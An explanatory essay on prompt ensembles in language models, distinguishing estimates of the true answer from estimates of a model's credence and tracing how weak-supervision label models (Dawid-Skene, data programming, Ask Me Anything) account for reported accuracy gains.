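# Prompt ensembles as estimates of the true answer or of the model's credence

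## Two things an average over prompts could estimate

A prompt ensemble is a set of differently worded prompts that pose the same question to one language model, together with a rule for combining the answers. Researchers build ensembles because a single answer depends on the prompt's wording, and the combined answer is often more accurate than a typical single one. The combined answer can serve as an estimate of the correct answer. It can also serve as an estimate of the model's confidence, if a language model has anything that can be called confidence, but this use requires different evidence.

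### Prompts, votes and aggregators

A language model is a program that takes in a text and computes a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Repeatedly picking one and adding it to the text produces an answer. The input text, called the prompt, contains an instruction, the question, and sometimes a few worked examples. Because the computation starts from the prompt's exact wording, two prompts with the same meaning may give different answers.

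*Ask Me Anything* (Arora, Narayan and colleagues, 2022) contains much of the vocabulary for combining answers. In one of its examples, John invites Mark to watch *Jurassic Park* at the theatre, and the task is to decide whether the claim "John went to the park" is true. One prompt asks whether John went to the park. Another asks where John went, and the answer "theater" counts as a no. A vote is the answer that one prompt yields on one item, so *m* prompts give *m* votes per item. The aggregator is the rule that turns those votes into a single answer or probability. Majority vote, the simplest aggregator, weights all prompts equally and returns the most frequent vote. Weak-supervision methods fit a label model, which estimates how reliable each prompt is. When the prompts ask for probabilities instead of a yes or no, the aggregator can take the mean.

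Rewording a question affects a model's answers to single questions far more than its accuracy over a whole benchmark. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models paraphrases of factual and mathematical questions. They used automatic filters to remove paraphrases that shifted the meaning, and switched off random sampling so that only the wording could change the answer. Benchmark accuracy typically moved by no more than 5%, but up to 23% of questions changed between correct and incorrect, and up to 47% of the paraphrase sets contained conflicting answers. An average can hide these changes. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, GPT-3.5's majority vote across wordings was half a point more accurate than its answers to the original wording, yet the two gave different results on 16.5% of the questions.

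Some of the prompt sensitivity that earlier studies reported came from crude scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran seven models under 12 prompt templates. Under a rigid scoring rule, Gemma-2's accuracy on a set of multiple-choice science questions ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When a second language model judged whether each answer matched the correct one in meaning, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. Human annotators also graded answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks, and the grade was the same under all 12 templates for 73% of the questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the share was 52%. Better scoring therefore makes average accuracy more stable, but the grades on many individual questions still change with the template. Faghih and colleagues found the same pattern.

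Repeating the same prompt would not settle them. *FormInv* (2026), a study of reworded theorems, used eight random samples per item to separate borderline answers from answers that reliably change with the wording. Claude Haiku's answers changed at least once for 37.5% of the theorems and reliably changed with the wording for 35.4%. For Claude Sonnet, the figures were 12.8% and 10.6%. Repeated runs of one wording therefore mostly converge on the answer specific to that wording.

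The rest of the prompt can affect the answer as much as the question does. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, a newer model than those in Faghih and colleagues' study, on whether contract clauses were covenants not to sue. With worked examples in the prompt, it answered yes on 304 of 308 clauses, although yes was correct for only about half. Removing the examples raised its accuracy on a subset of 154 clauses from 53.9% to 92.9%.

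### What an estimand is

An estimand is the quantity one is trying to estimate. Statisticians distinguish it from the estimator, the procedure that turns data into a number, and from the estimate, the resulting number.

Suppose police officers interview a witness to a road accident six times, and she puts the car's speed at 48, 50, 52, 55, 47 and 54 km/h. The average, 51, is probably a good estimate of what she believes, and more interviews would improve it. But if the car's data recorder logged 38 km/h, the average is 13 km/h too high, and a hundred more interviews would barely change that error. An investigator who knows that witnesses to such accidents overstate speeds might subtract a quarter from the average and get about 38. This adjustment uses the same six statements to give a better estimate of the speed but a worse estimate of the witness's belief.

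*What Is Your Estimand?* (2021), an article in the *American Sociological Review*, urges researchers to define the target quantity outside any statistical model, and then to state the assumptions under which data are informative about it. This advice suits prompt ensembles because two researchers can collect the same votes and apply the same aggregator while one is estimating the true answer and the other the model's credence. The assumptions that would justify one estimate may not justify the other.

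### The true answer and the model's credence

The true answer, *Y*, is the correct answer to the question, regardless of what the model believes. For a true-or-false claim, *Y* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Arora and colleagues aim to estimate *Y*. They describe the outputs of their prompts as votes for "the input's true label", and their aggregator returns the most probable label given all the votes.

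On this reading, an error is a disagreement with the gold label, the answer that a benchmark counts as correct. The gold label stands in for *Y* and can be wrong, but it does not depend on the tested model's answers. If the estimate is a probability *q*, a common measure of the error is the squared difference, (*q* − *Y*)².

The model's credence, *c*, is its degree of belief that the claim is true, from 0 (certain it is false) to 1 (certain it is true). The leaning, *B*, is the yes-or-no answer that the model favours across prompts. *B* is 1 when *c* is above one half and 0 when *c* is below it. When *c* is exactly one half, the model has no leaning.

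Whether language models have credences is an open question. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) judge it plausible that models do, but find the evidence inconclusive. They also doubt that current techniques would track credences even if models had them. One of their reasons is that the same model can give different probabilities for "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", so a rule that reads a credence off the probabilities under one prompt privileges that prompt arbitrarily. A natural reply is to combine answers over several wordings. Keeling and Street consider something similar and object that it would need a separate argument for why the result should reflect a credence.

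No benchmark supplies a gold label for *c*. An estimate of credence is wrong when it doesn't match the model's later responses and decisions. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, for instance, score an inferred degree of belief by how well it predicts responses that weren't used to form the estimate. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, compare the probabilities a model reports with the decisions it makes in a separate conversation. They require the decisions to shift systematically with the reported probability and to carry no information about the outcome beyond what the report contains. If a model reports a 30% chance of disease for each patient in a group, but its treatment decisions still pick out the patients who are ill, the report omits information that influenced the decisions. Yamin and colleagues call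 accuracy "conceptually distinct" from whether reports match the beliefs behind decisions, since a decision maker can sincerely hold an inaccurate belief.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, use both comparisons in a test of honesty. To find *B*, they ask a model about a proposition three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if the proposition is yes-or-no. They measure the model's accuracy by comparing *B* with the facts, and its honesty by comparing *B* with what the model states under pressure to lie. If the neutral answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief. Arora and colleagues would let the aggregator resolve the same conflict, because *Y* has a value whether or not the model's answers agree.

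### Ten prompts and a false claim

Suppose ten prompts ask a small language model, in different words, how probable it is that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The answers are 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.75, 0.75, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9, with a mean of 0.75. The capital is Canberra, so *Y* = 0. As an estimate of the truth, the mean has a squared error of 0.75² = 0.5625, which is worse than the 0.25 for an uninformative answer of one half. The mean may still match the model's credence exactly, but the ten answers cannot establish that it does. If all ten prompts bias the answers towards agreement, the model's credence might be 0.6.

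Take *c* to be 0.75 all the same, and let a different aggregator turn the same ten answers into 0.10. The ranking of the two estimates depends on the estimand:

| Estimate *q* | Squared error as an estimate of *Y* = 0 | Squared error as an estimate of *c* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.4225 |

A line of arithmetic connects the columns:

*q* − *Y* = (*q* − *c*) + (*c* − *Y*)

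The left-hand side is the error that a benchmark can detect. On the right, *q* − *c* is the error in measuring the model's credence, and *c* − *Y* is the model's error about the true answer. For the estimate of 0.10, these terms are −0.65 and 0.75. They nearly cancel, so the estimate scores very well against the gold label even though it is far from the model's credence.

### How the two estimates come apart

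An estimate of the true answer differs from an estimate of the model's credence when the model is wrong, when the aggregator adds information that the model did not use, or when the aggregator corrects a bias in the model.

When the model is wrong, its credence *c* is far from the truth *Y*, so even a perfect measurement of *c* is a poor estimate of *Y*. Adding prompts does not help. In the Sydney case, if the effects of wording cancel out, a larger ensemble gives an average closer to 0.75 but no closer to the truth.

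An aggregator can use outside information, such as a few labeled examples or a known proportion of true claims. Suppose it is told that only 5% of the claims in a batch are true, and suppose the model's 0.75 was based on even prior odds. Bayes' rule then multiplies the model's odds of 3 to 1 by 5 to 95, which gives odds of 3 to 19, or a probability of about 0.14. If the claim is false, 0.14 is a much better estimate of *Y* than 0.75. But the model never received the 5% figure, so its later answers and decisions will still fit 0.75 better.

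A bias can come from the model or from a prompt. If a model affirms claims too readily under every wording, and also acts on them, that readiness is part of its credence, so an aggregator that discounts its yes votes moves towards *Y* and away from *c*. In *Confidently Wrong*, GPT-5.4's bias towards yes came from the prompt format, since its share of yes answers fell from 98.7% to 45.5% under the simpler prompt. Discounting the yes votes from the biased prompt would bring the estimate closer to the truth and probably closer to the model's credence too. Accuracy rises in both cases, so the rise alone doesn't show which kind of bias the aggregator removed.

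The two estimands are easy to confuse because a credence is itself about the truth. For a well-informed model, *c* is close to *Y* on most questions, and on those questions a good estimate of one is also a good estimate of the other. If a claim is true and the model's credence is 0.97, an estimate of 0.95 differs from the credence by 0.02 and from the truth by 0.05. Ren and colleagues found that the more capable models of early 2025 were right on over 70% of the propositions in their test when nobody pressed them to lie. On such a set, a method that always recovered *B* would also look like a fairly good method of finding *Y*.

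Saying that a model "knows" an answer adds to the confusion. Faghih and colleagues treat a correct answer to at least one paraphrase as a sign that the model has the knowledge and retrieves it inconsistently. They are inferring the model's inner state from a match with the gold label. On a yes-or-no question, a model that guessed at random under each of ten wordings would match the label at least once with probability 1,023/1,024. Their questions call for free answers, where lucky matches are much rarer, so the inference is stronger, but it would be safer with evidence that the model relies on the answer elsewhere.

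For many purposes, it does not matter whether an average over prompts estimates the true answer or the model's credence. Keeling and Street point out that probability estimates used to guard against misinformation need to be calibrated, meaning that claims rated at 80% turn out true 80% of the time, but need not reflect a credence. Establishing whether a model is honest, however, requires finding out what the model believes, including where it is mistaken.

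A gain in accuracy directly shows that an ensemble's answers match the gold labels more often. The gain may come from averaging away accidents of wording, which measures the credence of a well-informed model more precisely. It may also come from adding information or correcting the model's bias, which makes the average a worse estimate of the model's credence. Do the accuracy gains from prompt ensembles support treating the average as an estimate of the true answer, of the model's credence, or of neither?

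## How weak supervision infers a true label from disagreeing prompts

Weak supervision estimates the correct answer, *Y*, by combining the outputs of labelers that make mistakes, with few or no known correct answers to check them against. The labelers can be people, computer rules or prompts. A label model estimates how reliable each labeler is from the agreements and disagreements among them. One of the earliest such models, from 1979, concerned medical records.

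### Error rates without an answer key

Clinicians make mistakes when they record facts about patients, and often nobody has the correct answers to check the records against. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate each clinician's error rate anyway, provided that several clinicians assess the same patients. In their data, anaesthetists rated 45 patients on a four-point scale.

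*Statistical Models of Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2020) sets out the model in modern notation. Each patient belongs to one hidden class, and each class has a prevalence, the share of patients who belong to it. Each clinician has an error matrix, which gives the probability of each rating for patients of each class. On a four-point scale the matrix has 16 entries, so it can record, for example, that one anaesthetist often rates class 2 patients as class 3 but rarely makes the opposite mistake. The model also assumes that different clinicians' ratings of a patient are independent once the patient's class is known.

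The patients' classes and the clinicians' error rates are both unknown, but each could be estimated from the other. Dawid and Skene used the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, which alternates between estimating the probable classes from the error rates and estimating the error rates from those probable classes.

Suppose three clinicians rate a patient fit for surgery and two rate the patient unfit. If the algorithm starts by weighting all ratings equally, it gives the patient a 60% probability of being fit. Each "unfit" rating then counts as 0.6 of an error and each "fit" rating as 0.4 of an error. Adding up these fractions over all patients gives an error rate for each clinician. The algorithm uses the error rates to recalculate the probability that each patient is fit, then uses those probabilities to update the error rates, and repeats both steps until the numbers settle. Dawid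 and Skene described the procedure as slow, but no round makes the observed ratings less probable under the model.

The same fitted model can be used to estimate several quantities. *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, part of the documentation for the statistical programming language Stan, gives three examples: how common a disease is in a population, how accurate a test is, and whether a particular patient has the disease. Prompt ensembles are mostly used for the third, with a question in place of the patient and prompts in place of the tests.

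### Written rules in place of people

Machine learning researchers took up the idea because classifiers usually need thousands of labeled examples, and paying experts to label them is expensive. In *Data Programming*, Ratner, De Sa and colleagues (2016) proposed that experts write short programs, called labeling functions, instead of labeling examples by hand. A labeling function takes an example and returns a vote of +1 or −1, or 0 if it abstains.

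One task is to decide whether a sentence that mentions a gene and a disease states that the gene causes the disease. One labeling function might look the pair up in an existing database. It would abstain on most sentences but usually be right when it voted. Another might apply a rule of thumb to the sentence's wording, so it would vote far more often but make more mistakes.

In the simplest version of the label model, each function has a fixed probability of voting and a fixed probability of being right when it votes. Given the true class, the functions err independently, and the two classes are equally common. Ratner and colleagues choose the probabilities that make the observed votes most likely. They note that this version is equivalent to the basic model for combining human annotators. Their fuller version lets users declare that some functions depend on each other, for example because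 two are similar or one corrects another's mistakes.

*Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) turned data programming into a software system. Users write labeling functions whose accuracies they don't know, and Snorkel estimates the labels without access to correct answers. The estimated labels then serve as training data for a classifier.

### Three labelers and three equations

The EM algorithm adjusts its estimates repeatedly, which makes it hard to see where the information about accuracy comes from. In *Fast and Three-rious*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) solve for the accuracies directly, using three labelers at a time. Their derivation uses only multiplication and square roots.

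Let *Y* be +1 if the true answer is yes and −1 if it is no. (The previous section used 1 and 0, but +1 and −1 make the algebra easier.) Let *v*₁, *v*₂ and *v*₃ be the votes of three prompts, coded the same way. The product *v*₁*v*₂ is +1 when the first two prompts agree and −1 when they disagree. Its mean over many questions is therefore the rate of agreement minus the rate of disagreement, which we can compute without an answer key.

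The product *v*₁*Y* is +1 when prompt 1 is right and −1 when it is wrong. If its mean is *a*₁, the prompt's accuracy is (1 + *a*₁)/2, so *a*₁ is 1 for a prompt that is always right and 0 for one that guesses at random. If yes and no are equally common among the true answers, and the prompt is equally accurate on both, *a*₁ is also the correlation between its votes and *Y*. We can't compute *a*₁ directly because *Y* is hidden.

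The two kinds of product are linked because *Y*² is always 1:

*v*₁*v*₂ = (*v*₁*Y*)(*v*₂*Y*)

Now suppose that the votes are conditionally independent given *Y*, and that each prompt is as accurate on yes questions as on no questions. Whether prompt 1 is right then gives no information about whether prompt 2 is right, so the mean of the product equals the product of the means:

mean of *v*₁*v*₂ = *a*₁*a*₂

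The left-hand side is observable. The right-hand side contains two unknowns, so one pair of prompts can't determine them. If two prompts agree on 74% of the questions, their accuracies could be 90% and 80%, or 100% and 74%. A third prompt adds one unknown and two equations, which is enough to determine all three accuracies.

Suppose three prompts answer the same 1,000 questions. Prompts 1 and 2 agree on 740, prompts 1 and 3 on 660, and prompts 2 and 3 on 620. The mean products are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24:

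*a*₁*a*₂ = 0.48

*a*₁*a*₃ = 0.32

*a*₂*a*₃ = 0.24

Multiplying 0.48 by 0.32 and dividing by 0.24 cancels *a*₂ and *a*₃ and leaves *a*₁² = 0.64. The positive root is *a*₁ = 0.8, which gives *a*₂ = 0.6 and *a*₃ = 0.4. The three accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70%.

Real data are finite, so observed rates of agreement differ somewhat from the rates the model predicts. With more than three labelers, different sets of three give slightly different estimates of the same labeler's accuracy, and Fu and colleagues take the mean or median of these estimates.

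### Weighting the votes

Once the accuracies are known, Bayes' rule turns each set of votes into a probability. Suppose yes and no are equally common, the 90% prompt says yes, and the 80% and 70% prompts say no. If the true answer is yes, the probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054. If it is no, the probability is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056. The probability of yes is therefore 0.054/(0.054 + 0.056), or about 0.49.

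A majority vote counts the same votes as two to one for no. In the label model they are almost a tie, because the 90% prompt's vote weighs nearly as much as the other two combined. The table gives the result for each combination of votes in which the 90% prompt votes yes, and the cases in which it votes no are mirror images.

| 90% prompt | 80% prompt | 70% prompt | Share of yes votes | Probability of yes |
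|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| yes | yes | no | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| yes | no | no | 0.33 | 0.49 |

In this example the label model never changes the majority's answer, but it changes the probability considerably. If prompt 1 were slightly more accurate, at 91%, a yes from it and a no from the other two would give yes a probability of 0.52, and the label model would answer yes despite the majority.

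### The job of each assumption

Conditional independence makes the mean product equal to *a*₁*a*₂. It means that two prompts agree more often than chance only because both are correlated with *Y*. If two prompts also share mistakes, they agree more often than their accuracies alone would produce, and the equations overestimate both accuracies.

Choosing the sign requires assuming that labelers do better than chance, because −0.8, −0.6 and −0.4 satisfy the three equations just as well as 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The negative values describe prompts with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%, and a hidden variable with its sign reversed. We therefore can't tell from the votes alone whether the labelers are good or bad. Fu and colleagues require the votes to be better than random on average. Pullin and colleagues, who estimate the Dawid–Skene model with Bayesian methods, build a similar assumption into their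 prior. By default, the prior is set to an accuracy of 60% and carries about as much weight as eight imaginary ratings for each class.

The class balance, the proportion of true answers that are yes, sets the starting odds in Bayes' rule. The calculation above used even odds. If 60% of the true answers were yes, the same three votes would give a probability of 0.59 instead of 0.49, and the inferred label would be yes. Fu and colleagues ask the user to supply the class balance but note that other methods can estimate it from the votes.

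Such estimation is possible because three yes-or-no votes can form eight patterns, whose frequencies add up to 1 and so provide seven independent numbers. If each prompt can have one accuracy on yes questions and another on no questions, there are also seven numbers to estimate, six accuracies and the class balance. The Dawid–Skene model estimates these together, so it doesn't need the three-equation version's simplifying assumption that each prompt is equally accurate on yes and no questions. It still needs the votes to be independent given the true answer, and some reason to prefer one labeling of the hidden classes to its reverse.

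### The user names the hidden variable

In the equations, *Y* is only a variable with two values that accounts for the agreement between the votes. Any other variable that accounts for the agreement in the same way satisfies the same equations, so they don't require *Y* to be the true label.

Suppose several anaesthetists learned from the same manual, which wrongly classes some healthy patients as unfit for surgery. Each anaesthetist occasionally misapplies the manual, independently of the others, so their ratings are conditionally independent given the manual's classification. With enough patients, the Dawid–Skene model recovers that classification and how often each anaesthetist departs from it. A hospital that treats these departures as medical errors will count an anaesthetist as wrong for correctly passing a healthy patient whom the manual rejects. The hospital can't detect this from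 the ratings, because anaesthetists who were tracking the patients' actual fitness could have produced the same ones.

The same is true of prompts. The accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% in the worked example could equally be the rates at which three prompts match the true answer or the rates at which they match the model's leaning, *B*, regardless of the true answer. A researcher who calls the hidden variable "the true label" adds an assumption that the calculation neither uses nor tests.

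Statisticians in this field are often careful about calling the inferred label true. Dawid and Skene put the patient's "true" response in quotation marks. Pullin and colleagues aim to estimate the true class "to the extent that this is meaningful and well-defined". *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) extends the Dawid–Skene model to let items vary in difficulty, and describes the result as an inference about "consensus categories".

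*Data Programming* explicitly states a version of the missing assumption. Ratner and colleagues prove that their method can learn accurate parameters from unlabeled data under several conditions, including that the model correctly describes how the votes and the true classes occur together. Votes alone can show whether the model describes the votes. Checking whether it also describes their relationship to the true classes requires some correct answers, or an independent argument that the labelers' agreement comes from the truth.

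### The procedure of *Ask Me Anything*

Arora and colleagues apply weak supervision to prompts. They produce several votes on each item, learn which prompts depend on each other, estimate the prompts' accuracies, and return the most probable label.

The votes come from prompt chains, in which the model's output under one prompt becomes part of the next. The first prompt asks the model to turn a claim into a question and gives worked examples, such as turning "Jack camped with Mark" into "Did Jack camp with Mark?" The next prompt asks the model to answer that question, using any passage that came with the claim. Arora and colleagues use three to six chains per task, varying the worked examples and the style of question. A chain may produce a yes-or-no question, a question beginning with "who" or "where", a multiple-choice question or a sentence with a gap to fill.

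Some answers need translating into the task's categories. When classifying a description of an academic journal, the model tended to answer "journal", which was sensible but wasn't one of the permitted categories. Given a further prompt to match "journal" to a category, it chose "written work".

Arora and colleagues turn tasks into questions, and they suggest that models handle this format better because it resembles more of their training text. In a sample of the text used to train one family of models, they found ordinary questions roughly a thousand times more often than instructions to output "true or false" or "yes or no".

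Arora and colleagues prefer a label model to majority vote because their prompts differ in quality. They point out that majority vote is equivalent to a label model with the strict assumptions that the prompts err independently and all have the same better-than-chance accuracy on every class. In their preliminary tests with sets of five prompts, the gap between the best and worst prompt was 9.6 percentage points when the templates varied and 12.1 points when only the worked examples varied.

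To learn which prompts depend on each other, Arora and colleagues collect votes on the test questions and on 1,000 further examples, ignoring the labels. They represent the dependencies as a graph with a node for each prompt and a node for the true label. In the main text, they define an edge between two prompts to mean that the prompts are conditionally independent given the label, which appears to be backwards. An edge usually marks dependence, and a missing edge marks conditional independence. Fu and colleagues follow this convention, and Arora and colleagues state it correctly in their appendix.

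The algorithm finds the edges from the inverse covariance matrix, a table computed from how the variables vary together. If the table included the hidden label, the entry for two conditionally independent prompts would be zero. Because the label is hidden, the algorithm can compute the table only for the votes, where the label's influence links even prompts that are otherwise unrelated. But this influence has a simple mathematical form, so the algorithm can separate it out. Large entries in the remaining table indicate prompts that depend on each other directly.

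In practice, Arora and colleagues use little of this structure. If every remaining entry is above a fixed threshold, they judge the data too noisy and assume that no prompts depend on each other. Otherwise they keep only the strongest link. With six prompts, the label model treats at most one of the 15 pairs as dependent.

The algorithm finds the accuracies by the same kind of reasoning as in the three equations. Each pair of prompts without an edge between them should have a zero in the full table, and each of these zeros gives an equation that the unknown accuracies must satisfy. The algorithm then uses the accuracies to compute the probability of each label given the votes, and returns the most probable label. Arora and colleagues use this aggregator on 15 of their 20 benchmarks. They use majority vote on the other five, where the range of possible answers makes a label model too complicated.

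Every step before the final scoring uses only the model's own outputs. Their link to the truth comes from describing them as votes for the "true label". But all the chains give the same model versions of the same claim, so their agreement could also reflect the model's leaning.

### Prompts that ask different questions

The prompts in *Language Models in the Loop* (Smith, Fries and colleagues, 2022) fit this second reading less well. Each is a question about a different feature of the item, rather than a rewording of the same question, and a person decides how the answer bears on the label.

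Suppose a website wants to detect spam among its comments. In Smith and colleagues' approach, someone who knows the site reads unlabeled comments, notices what spam tends to look like, and writes prompts about those features, rather than asking a language model directly whether each comment is spam. For example, they might use one prompt to ask the model whether a comment requests something of the reader. The same person then writes a label map, a rule that turns the model's answers into votes. For this prompt, a yes becomes a vote for spam, while a no becomes an abstention because plenty of spam makes no request.

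The person can test and revise the prompts on a few dozen to a few hundred hand-labeled comments. Snorkel's label model then uses the prompts' votes on a much larger unlabeled set to estimate how reliable each prompt is, and assigns each comment a probability of being spam.

Smith and colleagues use these probabilities to train an end classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that reads the comment itself. *Data Programming* describes how such training can account for uncertain labels. If the label model gives a comment a 49% probability of being spam, the training procedure averages the penalties for the two possible labels, with weights of 0.49 for spam and 0.51 for not spam. A comment with a 99% probability therefore pushes the classifier strongly towards the spam label, while a near tie has little effect. After training, the classifier works without the prompts or the language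 model, and it can label comments on which every prompt would have abstained.

The label map makes it hard to interpret the result as the language model's credence that a comment is spam. Smith and colleagues observe that a link to a music video might be spam on a news site but not on a video site. Suppose both sites use the prompt "Does this comment link to a music video?" and the model answers yes. The news site could map that answer to a vote for spam, and the video site could map it to a vote against. The model gave both sites the same answer, so the difference between the votes comes from what each site's staff know about their own comments.

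Smith and colleagues write that large models "know more than they realize", meaning that a model can answer many questions relevant to a task without being able to combine the answers. In their method, people choose the relevant questions and the label model combines the answers. The final label can therefore be more accurate than the language model's direct answer, even if the language model never comes to believe that the label is correct.

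## Where the reported accuracy gains come from

A prompt ensemble usually differs from its baseline in several ways. Its designers may have changed the format of the question, collected more answers, learned weights for the prompts, and added their own knowledge of the task. Any of these changes can raise accuracy, so the overall gain doesn't show how much came from combining the votes. Arora et al. and Smith et al. published enough detail about their 2022 experiments to separate some of these effects.

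### A gain measured before any voting

In the abstract of *Ask Me Anything*, Arora and colleagues report an average improvement of 10.2 percentage points over few-shot prompting, which gives the model a few worked examples (here three) with the task in its usual format. They calculated this improvement from the average accuracy of the individual prompt chains, before combining any answers, so it comes from turning tasks into questions rather than from the combined vote.

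The improvement averaged 11 to 12 points in three of the four model families tested, but only 2.9 points in T0, which its developers had already trained on many prompted tasks.

The results for GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion parameters, show the contribution of each step:

| Benchmark | Task | Few-shot prompt | Average reformatted chain | Combined chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB | Judge a statement against a passage | 25.0 | 83.3 | 83.9 |
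| WSC | Find what a pronoun refers to | 36.5 | 74.7 | 77.9 |
| RTE | Judge a statement against a passage | 58.8 | 61.7 | 75.1 |
| COPA | Choose the more plausible alternative | 77.0 | 58.2 | 84.0 |
| NQ | Recall a fact | 13.7 | 19.7 | 19.6 |
| WebQs | Recall a fact | 29.1 | 44.2 | 44.1 |

On CB, reformatting added 58.3 points and combining the chains added 0.6. On WSC, reformatting added 38.2 points and combining added 3.2. RTE is the main exception, since most of its gain came from combining the chains.

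COPA appears to be another exception because abstentions distort its middle figure. When a chain gives no usable answer, the average for individual chains falls, but the combined answer can still rely on the chains that did vote. Arora and colleagues give the same warning about StoryCloze, where the score rose from 76.3 to 87.8. Across the other 18 benchmarks, the average score rises from 46.6 with few-shot prompts to 58.9 after reformatting and 61.4 after combining, so reformatting accounts for about five sixths of the total gain.

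Part of the benefit of reformatting probably came from removing a bias towards certain answer words. With eight worked examples in the usual format, GPT-J scored 22.0 on CB. Calibration raised this to 58.9 without changing the question. This technique measures the model's bias towards each answer using inputs with no content, such as "N/A", and then corrects for it.

Other changes made the problem easier or added context to the prompt. One WSC item asks what "his" refers to in "Mark went to the park with his dog". Asking such items as ordinary questions brought the benchmark score to 69.2, and picking out the phrase "his dog" and asking "Whose dog?" brought it to 74.7. On WebQs, Arora and colleagues had the model write relevant background, then answer with that background in the prompt.

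### What voting added

Voting did little to improve accuracy when the prompts were not reformatted. Arora and colleagues wrote five prompts in the format that GPT-3's developers had used, each with different worked examples. GPT-J's majority vote was 2.2 points more accurate than the average prompt on CB, but 2 points less accurate on RTE.

A vote can lower accuracy because it amplifies whichever answer the model gives more often. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question under three different prompts, with an independent 60% chance of being correct each time. The majority is right with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648. If the chance is 40% each time, the majority is right with probability 0.352. Voting therefore raises accuracy on questions the model usually gets right and lowers it on those it usually gets wrong. Both effects are weaker when the prompts share errors.

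Reformatted prompts were mostly good enough for voting to help. Arora and colleagues compared majority vote with the average chain on 15 benchmarks. Without COPA and StoryCloze, the average gain from majority vote was 2.2 points.

It did not help on NQ or WebQs, where both scores fell by 0.1. These benchmarks are closed-book, so the model has to recall the answer instead of finding it in a passage. They also come closer than the reading tasks to measuring what a model believes about the world.

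A test on T0 comes closer to measuring the effect of rewording alone. Arora and colleagues took ten prompts per task from a public collection and combined the answers without applying their own reformatting. Over four tasks, majority vote beat T0's previously published average by about 3.7 points, and weak supervision beat it by 6.1. The majority-vote gain came from CB, where accuracy rose from 45.4% to 60.7%. On the other three tasks, majority vote was 0.3 points worse on average, and on RTE accuracy fell from 64.6% to 60.6%. Weak supervision still gained about 3 points on average on those three.

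### What learned weights added

Arora and colleagues report that weak supervision did at least as well as majority vote on 16 of 20 benchmarks. But on five of those 16, their method uses majority vote, so a tie was certain. On the other 15 benchmarks, where it uses a label model, it did better on six, tied on five and did worse on four, by at most one point.

The paper reports a maximum gain over majority vote of 8.7 points, but its detailed results show a slightly larger one on RTE, from 66.0 to 75.1, or about 25 of the benchmark's 277 questions. The average gain on the other 14 benchmarks was only 0.4 points.

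RTE also dominates the gain from modelling dependence between prompts. Arora and colleagues report that this step raised accuracy by up to 9.6 points, with an average of 2.2 over the nine tasks where the algorithm found dependence. RTE and StoryCloze accounted for more than three quarters of the total gain, and the other seven tasks gained an average of 0.7 points. When the label model treated the prompts as independent, it scored 65.1 on RTE, slightly below majority vote.

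Giving more weight to more accurate prompts rarely helped either. When Arora and colleagues did this using each prompt's accuracy on 1,000 labeled examples, the weighted vote beat an unweighted majority on only two of the 15 benchmarks, RTE and BoolQ. With three to six prompts of similar quality, weighted and unweighted votes will usually pick the same answer.

Learned weights can help more when the labelers differ more. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) used different language models as labelers, and its proposed weighting methods usually beat both majority vote and the Dawid–Skene model. But *Stronger Than You Think* (2025), a study of weak supervision on text classification, found that majority vote and Dawid–Skene did best among the label models it tested.

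Nguyen and Nguyen (2024), in *Employing Label Models on ChatGPT Answers Improves Legal Text Entailment Performance*, asked ChatGPT the same legal questions ten times with the same prompt and combined the answers using label models, which estimate how reliable each source of answers is. They report a rise in accuracy from 70.64% to 76.15%, but the second figure is for the best of ten temperatures (settings that control how random the answers are). Averaged over all the temperatures and label models, accuracy was 73.2%, against 70.9% for single runs. Because every run used the same prompt, all the runs were equally reliable in expectation. The label models therefore had no real differences in reliability to learn, and the gain must come from averaging out randomness.

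### Votes that carry human knowledge

Smith and colleagues report larger gains, but their prompts are about features of an item and rely on a person to map the answers to labels. They used three datasets from WRENCH, a benchmark for weak supervision. Two of the tasks were to find spam, in YouTube comments and in text messages, and the third was to decide whether a text describes two people as married. WRENCH includes labeling rules written as code, which Smith and colleagues translated into prompts.

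The baseline was a single direct question, such as "Is the following comment spam?" For both the baseline and the feature prompts, Smith and colleagues used the model's answers to label training data for a smaller classifier and then scored the classifier. With T0++, an 11-billion-parameter version of T0, the feature prompts raised accuracy on YouTube from 58.7% to 92.0%. For the other two tasks they report F1, a score from 0 to 100 that is high only if a classifier finds most of the positive cases and wrongly flags few others. F1 rose from 83.2 to 91.8 on text messages and from 41.5 to 62.9 on marriages.

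The feature prompts were less reliable with three of OpenAI's InstructGPT models. Four of the nine scores fell, including Curie's F1 on marriages, which dropped from 49.6 to 41.0. But Curie's accuracy on YouTube rose from 52.8% to 77.7%.

The separate classifier accounts for some of the differences. In an appendix, Smith and colleagues also score T0++'s direct answers without training a classifier on them:

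| Task | T0++ asked directly | Classifier trained on direct answers | Classifier trained on feature prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube spam (accuracy) | 55.6 | 58.7 | 92.0 |
| Text-message spam (F1) | 34.0 | 83.2 | 91.8 |
| Marriages (F1) | 63.0 | 41.5 | 62.9 |

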